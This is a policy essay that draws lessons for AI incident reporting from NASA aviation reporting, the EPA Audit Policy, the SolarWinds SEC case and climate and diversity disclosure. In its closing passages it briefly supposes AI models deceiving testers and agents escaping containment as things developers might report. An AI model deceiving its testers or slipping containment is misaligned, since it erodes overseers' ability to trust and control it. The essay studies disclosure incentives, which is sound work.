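NASA succeeded as a recipient of safety reports because it understood flying, could not punish anyone and had the regulator's written promise not to ask for names. None of the bodies that might receive AI developers' reports has all three advantages. The federal testing centre, CAISSI, has the expertise, but its staff reportedly answer informally to a White House office. The FTC chairman co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so a developer reporting to it would be in much the same position as the pilots of 1975, when the FAA asked them to confess to it even though it could fine them. An independent evaluator such as METR has expertise and no power to punish, but investigators could demand its files.

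A promise that depends on officials' goodwill is also less reassuring than one written into law. According to GAIN Working Group E, New Zealand's aviation regulator tried to prosecute only recklessness, but the country's aviation law still made careless mistakes an offence. The regulator concluded that it could not fully convince pilots of its good intentions until parliament changed the wording. The Super Intelligence Force's November 2026 request to agencies for liability relief has the same weakness, even if it covers developers.

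The FAA helps fund the American aviation reporting system, but NASA has kept reporters' names from the FAA since 1976. The government could likewise fund a recipient for AI reports without being able to see the names, provided that a law or binding regulation denied prosecutors access.

Engineers and safety testers are the people at AI companies most like pilots. There are thousands of them, they see small failures every week, and they mainly fear dismissal or a damaged career, which a law can help prevent. Denmark's law protects reporters from discipline by employers as well as from prosecutors, and anyone in American aviation may report what a colleague or a company did. Similar protection for AI staff would bring out findings that a developer had decided not to publish, whatever its reason. It would work less well in a small team, where managers could easily guess who had seen a particular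 test result, and developers would object that staff might disclose trade secrets in their reports.

For the companies, the most useful Danish lesson may be to combine protection for people who report with a duty to report. In the earlier condition for reporting an incident, $c < qh$, Danish lawmakers lowered the burden of reporting, $c$, by granting immunity and raised the penalty for concealment, $h$, by fining people who kept quiet. The White House raised both $c$ and $h$ in October 2026.

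## Pollution, cybersecurity, climate and diversity reporting under official pressure

Aviation's protections mostly cover individuals, who lose little if a report makes their airline look bad, but an AI developer that publishes a system card or reports an incident exposes itself. American companies have long faced similar choices about disclosing pollution, weak computer security, and their climate and diversity programmes, and officials have pressed them in different ways. Environmental regulators punished companies for breaking rules and were more lenient with those that reported their own violations. Opponents of diversity programmes objected to what the companies were reporting.

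### The bargain offered to polluters

In the early 1990s several American companies examined their own plants, found that practices they had thought harmless were causing illegal emissions, and told the regulators, who fined them heavily. The best-known case involved the brewer Coors in Colorado. Officials there argued that the case would not discourage other companies from auditing themselves, because Coors's audit had not been truly voluntary, but businesses disagreed.

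The dispute mattered because regulators cannot do this searching themselves. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, whose technicians had to monitor 140,000 points in Texas for leaks, producing between four and seven million data points. A company that searches this thoroughly also creates evidence against itself. An unhappy employee can leak it, and a court can order loyal employees to testify about it.

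In 1993, US states began passing laws to reassure companies. Privilege laws kept companies' self-audit documents out of court. Immunity laws went further and spared companies penalties for violations they reported and corrected. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought some of these laws amounted to secrecy and amnesty, and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that adopted them.

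The agency made its own offer in December 1995, known as the Audit Policy. A federal pollution fine has two parts. The gravity part is a punishment based on how serious the violation was, and the economic-benefit part recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule. Under the revised text in EPA (2000), a company that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity part. A company that meets all of them except finding the violation through a systematic audit has the gravity part cut by 75%. The agency also generally won't recommend criminal prosecution.

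To qualify for leniency, a company must report a violation within 21 days of discovering it, before any inspector or plaintiff has begun to pursue it, and normally fix the problem within 60 days. The violation must not have caused serious harm or repeated a similar one at the same site within three years. Violations found through monitoring that the law already required don't qualify. If lawmakers copied this condition for AI, a statute requiring developers to run certain tests would also remove the leniency for anything those tests found.

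Nearly 28,000 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1995 and 2020, and the agency refused leniency because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times, according to EHS Daily Advisor. The number of companies reporting rose steadily through 2002, dropped sharply in 2003, peaked in 2005 and fell for the next two years, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. The policy's main terms had not changed since 2000, so something else caused these later changes.

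### Whether inspections bring confessions

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel assembled a dataset of companies' use of the Audit Policy to compare how enforcement, legal protection, pressure from local communities and company characteristics influenced self-reporting. *Turning Themselves In*, the working-paper version of the study they published in 2008, found that facilities were more likely to report if inspectors had visited recently or regulators had taken action against them. Larger facilities and those the agency had targeted in a narrow enforcement campaign also reported more.

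*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) found much the same among about 631,000 facilities that handled hazardous waste. It jointly estimated which facilities reported a violation in 2001 and which were inspected in 2002, since a facility that expects an inspection has more reason to report. Facilities inspected more often over the previous five years were more likely to report, and those not inspected at all in that time were less likely to.

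Stafford's results on state laws are the most useful for AI policy. A typical facility had about a 0.02% chance of reporting in a given year, and a state immunity law roughly doubled that to about 0.04%. Privilege laws had no detectable effect, and Short and Toffel found none either. Stafford's explanation is that privilege makes an audit less risky but gives a company no reason to tell anyone the result. The AI incident laws in California and New York offer even weaker protection than privilege laws, because they restrict who may read a report but not how officials may use it.

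The immunity result has two weaknesses. First, among the roughly 35,000 facilities that generated the most waste, the estimated effect was smaller and could easily have been zero. These facilities most resemble frontier developers because they are large and well known and have plenty of lawyers. Second, states did not adopt the laws at random. Stafford (2006), in *State Adoption of Environmental Audit Initiatives*, found that a state's politics and its relations with the federal government explained adoption better than its environmental conditions did. States that passed immunity laws because they were friendly to business may also have had regulators whom companies trusted more.

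*Corporate Self Policing and the Environment* contradicts the finding on inspections. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies that had not used it but had been caught breaking an environmental law. It reported no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy, and concluded that regulators could do relatively little to encourage self-reporting.

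The choice of comparison group may explain the disagreement. Every company in that group had already come to the regulators' attention, presumably often through an inspection, so the study could compare disclosers only with other companies that regulators were watching. Results from Short and Toffel and from Stafford suggest that the larger difference is between companies that inspectors visit and those they never visit. If so, the evidence favours the view that companies report more when they face a real chance of getting caught, but the question is not settled.

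In 2001, inspectors visited about 3% of the facilities Stafford studied and found violations at roughly a third of those they visited. Nobody inspects AI developers in this way. Victims and outside researchers have done most of the detecting, and they are much better at detecting attacks on other people's systems than unflattering test results that a company never published.

### Small confessions

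Pfaff and Sanchirico studied which violations companies disclosed. They coded the agency's paper files on 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, and found that these differed greatly from more than 20,000 violations that regulators had pursued in the ordinary way.

| | Reported under the Audit Policy | Pursued by regulators in the agency's own proceedings |
|---|---|---|
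| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.7% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 82.3% |
| Average fine before any reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 |

Fines in cases that went to court averaged more than $527,000, though a few very large fines raise the average. The gap also appeared within most individual laws, so it doesn't arise only because companies reported under different statutes.

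Large totals can be misleading. In 1998 the agency publicised 600 violations at 314 facilities, but 511 of them came from one telephone company, GTE, which had failed to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The agency apparently counted each battery separately.

The structure of the fine probably explains much of this. Suppose the total fine is $F$, a share $x$ of it is the gravity part, and the regulator would discover the violation anyway with probability $p$. A company that reports pays only the economic-benefit part, $F(1-x)$. One that stays silent expects to pay $pF$. Reporting is cheaper when

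$$F(1-x) < pF, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad x > 1 - p.$$

A company's incentive to report depends on the share of the fine that the regulator forgives, not on the fine's size, so doubling every penalty would not bring in more reports. GTE's economic benefit was $52,264 and its gravity penalty $2.38 million, so the company gained by reporting if it thought the chance of discovery was more than about 2%. If a factory saved so much by not installing pollution controls that economic benefit makes up half its fine, it would gain by reporting only if it thought discovery was more likely than not.

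An AI developer could also gain a lot from the lapse behind a serious failure, perhaps by avoiding the cost of a secure test environment or by selling a model for months when it should have held it back. A regulator that waived the penalty but reclaimed those gains would probably receive many reports of paperwork errors and few of badly contained agents. Letting developers keep the gains would bring in more reports, but it would also let them profit from carelessness and then confess.

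Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other explanations. Companies may disclose minor violations to keep regulators busy or win their goodwill, and paperwork violations may be easier to find. Private lawsuits could also matter, because people harmed by illegal emissions have a better chance of suing over them than over a late form that the company has since filed, and the agency can't waive a private claim. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, and they can't show how many companies audited themselves, fixed what they found and told nobody.

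In Stafford's model, a company that decides to audit has only two sensible options, to fix the problem and report it or to fix it and keep quiet. There is no point in paying to find a fault it won't fix. A factory that quietly repairs a leak still stops the pollution, so the regulator loses little. But when a developer quietly trains a bad habit out of its model, other developers may not learn that their own models could have it too. AI regulators therefore have a reason, which environmental regulators mostly lack, to insist on disclosure.

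### What companies got for confessing

Polluters that reported violations were also inspected less afterwards. For a typical facility in Stafford's data, reporting a violation in 2001 cut the estimated chance of an inspection in 2002 from 1.87% to 0.04%. For a typical facility with a record of violations, the chance fell from about 15% to under 0.1%. The exact figures are not very reliable because only 325 facilities in her data had reported violations, but averaging across all facilities also gives a fall of about four fifths.

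Regulators could be mistaken to treat these companies more lightly, since a company could confess to something trivial and then pollute freely while inspectors stayed away. Stafford takes this possibility seriously. But Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance, and concluded that the lighter treatment was warranted. The results are compatible if most companies reported in good faith and a few did so to avoid scrutiny.

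By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the most about their incidents in the summer of 2026 and received the Federal Trade Commission's first demands that October. Part of the difference is scale, because an attack on another company would fail, or come close to failing, the Audit Policy's condition about serious harm. But a waste handler that came forward in 2001 could reasonably expect to hear less from regulators, and no official had given AI developers reason to expect the same.

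The EPA also made reporting easy with an online portal that automatically resolves the more routine disclosures and has separate terms for small businesses and for owners who have just bought a facility. The portal suits paperwork violations, which companies were already willing to admit.

### The SolarWinds case

SolarWinds sells software that other organisations use to manage their networks. Hackers inserted malicious code into its updates to reach its customers, including federal agencies. The attack, known as Sunburst, came to light in 2020, and the US government later attributed it to Russian intelligence. On October 30, 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about its security.

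The SEC based much of its case on comparing SolarWinds' public statements with what its own staff had written about its weaknesses. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* describes security professionals' fear that this strategy would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and lead security chiefs to stop documenting vulnerabilities. Naming Brown personally increased that fear, because an employee sued individually can't treat the lawsuit as a business expense and will be more careful about what to put in an email.

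In July 2024 the judge threw out most of the claims. According to Perkins Coie's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, the court held that the notices the company filed with the SEC in December 2020, after the attack, were not misleading. It treated most of the company's earlier boasts as puffery, sales talk too vague to deceive an investor, and found that the rules on internal accounting controls did not cover cybersecurity. One set of fraud claims survived, concerning a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website that Brown had allegedly promoted although he knew, or recklessly ignored, that it was wrong.

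Even that would have been hard to win. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* (2025) notes that Brown had not drafted the statement, and that the company had published it for customers nearly a year before it sold shares to the public. SolarWinds asked for judgment without a trial in April 2025, and on July 2 the two sides told the court they had settled in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025).

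The SEC dropped the case on November 20, 2025, and cannot sue again over the same conduct. The SEC (2025) said it acted "in the exercise of its discretion" and cautioned against reading the decision as its position on other cases. SolarWinds and Brown admitted nothing, but gave up any claims against the agency over its investigation in return for the dismissal, as Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* explains. The agency did not say why it changed its mind. The reason could be the change in its leadership and enforcement priorities since 2023, or the weakness of the surviving claim.

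The warning about candid records remained a prediction, made largely by people whose profession the case threatened. It is very hard to test, because there is no record of a risk assessment that a security chief decided not to write. Companies had another reason to be careful with such documents, since customers and shareholders who sue after a breach can demand them too. The dismissal removed the threat to Brown, but a later commission could bring a similar case against another company.

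The part of the case that survived longest concerned a public boast about security. A company can avoid that kind of legal claim by making more modest public statements, which leaves outsiders better informed, or by improving its security, which leaves them better protected. It can also make sure that no one inside writes down anything that contradicts the boast. The lawsuit pushed companies towards all three responses, of which the last is the easiest.

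AI developers now face the same choice. The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic covered both marketing material and internal documents about safeguards, and California has accused OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. A developer that advertises its models as safe while its engineers record the opposite faces much the same legal risk as SolarWinds did. Publishing the engineers' findings in a system card largely removes that discrepancy, which gives developers a reason to disclose that doesn't depend on goodwill from Washington.

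### Climate and diversity

Officials who attacked corporate climate and diversity policies wanted companies to do less in both areas, and had little interest in better reporting on either. Their attacks are therefore the closest parallel to calling AI risk research scaremongering.

Pressure on diversity programmes grew after June 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. The next month, a group of Republican state attorneys general warned the heads of the largest US companies that racial preferences in hiring could be illegal too. In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14173 told federal agencies to propose large companies for investigation over their diversity programmes. It also required government contractors to certify that they ran no illegal ones, and contractors that certified falsely faced heavy liability.

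In a count of annual reports filed by March 2025, The New York Times found that the number of S&P 500 companies using the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion" had fallen by more than half in a year. Most of the companies still described some kind of diversity effort in other words. A company can delete the phrase without changing the programme, so counts like this overstate how much reporting stopped.

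Participation in outside surveys is a better measure, since a company either answers or doesn't. The Human Rights Campaign, a gay and transgender rights group, publishes a yearly index that scores employers on their policies. About two thirds fewer Fortune 500 companies took part in the 2026 edition than the year before. Companies were also under pressure from the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who had been urging them to leave the index since 2024, and several left before Trump returned to office. Still, this one-year fall is far larger than any in developers' safety reporting, where the Transparency Index fell by five or six points among the companies it scored twice.

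Some companies cut back their diversity work as well as their reporting on it. Meta ended most of its diversity programmes in January 2025, and Google dropped its targets for hiring from under-represented groups a month later. By the end of that year Google, Microsoft and Meta had all stopped publishing workforce diversity figures. A company that has dropped its hiring targets has less reason to publish such figures, so these cases can't show that fear made companies stop reporting while their behaviour stayed the same.

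On climate, it is easier to separate what companies do from what they say. In March 2024 the SEC adopted a rule requiring companies to disclose climate risks. It paused the rule within weeks after opponents sued, and in March 2025 it stopped defending it in court. Republican attorneys general and members of Congress had meanwhile been investigating financial firms for cooperating on climate goals. In a 2025 survey of American executives by the ratings firm EcoVadis, most said their companies were maintaining or increasing spending on sustainability. Nearly a third said they were spending more while saying less about it. Executives may exaggerate their companies' efforts in such surveys, but those trying to look good have little reason to admit saying less.

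Companies had begun to say less about their climate targets before most of this happened. In 2022 the consultancy South Pole surveyed about 1,200 companies in a dozen countries, many of them outside the United States, and found that roughly a quarter of those with science-based climate targets did not plan to publicise them. Environmental campaigners were then accusing companies of greenwashing, or claiming to be greener than they were, and a company that said nothing could avoid that charge. The same argument applies to criticism of AI developers for poor or missing system cards, where critics who favour disclosure may also have discouraged it before hostile officials did.

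### Penalties for hiding and penalties for telling

These cases differ mainly in whether a company could improve its position by telling officials more.

| Subject | What officials penalised | What a company gained by reporting | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | Violations, with less for those who confessed | A smaller fine and fewer inspections | More reports where inspectors were active, mostly of small violations |
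| SolarWinds | A gap between public claims and internal records | A smaller gap to sue over | Feared loss of candid records, never measured |
| Diversity | The programmes that companies were reporting | Nothing, and the figures could become evidence | Fell sharply, though some programmes ended too |
| Climate | Climate policies and cooperation on them | Little from federal officials | Quieter, with spending mostly maintained |

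In the earlier notation, environmental enforcement raised the harm to a company from hiding something, $qh$, and the Audit Policy lowered the harm from reporting it, $c$. The attacks on diversity raised $c$ and left $h$ at zero, because no federal official would punish a company for failing to mention its diversity programme. Even a company that had broken no law was therefore safer staying silent.

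The 2025 accusations that AI developers were fear-mongering and Trump's "hoax" posts resemble the campaign against diversity, because officials objected to the subject itself. The October 2026 demand for immediate incident reports resembles environmental enforcement, because officials were angry about delay. But the White House offered developers nothing like the Audit Policy's reduced penalties, so a developer that reported late had little reason to expect better treatment than one that never reported and was not found out.

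Under an administration hostile to both diversity efforts and warnings about AI risk, Google and Meta stopped publishing diversity figures but continued to publish bad news about AI models such as Argon and Muse Spark. This is probably because the diversity order carried legal penalties, while officials' insults about AI risk did not. Workforce figures can also help someone bring a discrimination case, whichever side they are on. And officials attacked Anthropic mostly for its forecasts and lobbying, so a company could publish a frank system card without repeating anything they had objected to. An order that made federal contractors certify that they did no "alarmist" safety research would be much more like the diversity order, and the response to the diversity order suggests that many companies would comply quickly.

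AI developers also have more to lose by withholding risk information than companies do by withholding diversity data. Few customers choose a search engine or a cloud provider because of its workforce statistics, but businesses that build products on an AI model want to know how it fails. Companies that sell mainly to such businesses scored highest for transparency. Several laws now also require some of the information in system cards. Hostility from federal officials could not by itself have removed these reasons to disclose.

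The pollution comparison is weak for a different reason, because most findings in a system card involve no broken rule. A factory that exceeds its permit has broken a specific emissions limit, so the company and the regulator both know what the violation is. An amnesty would not encourage a developer to report that its model deceived testers, because there is no violation to forgive. The developer would need some assurance that officials, investors and courts will not treat an honest test result as an admission of wrongdoing, and neither the EPA nor the SEC ever had to give companies that assurance.
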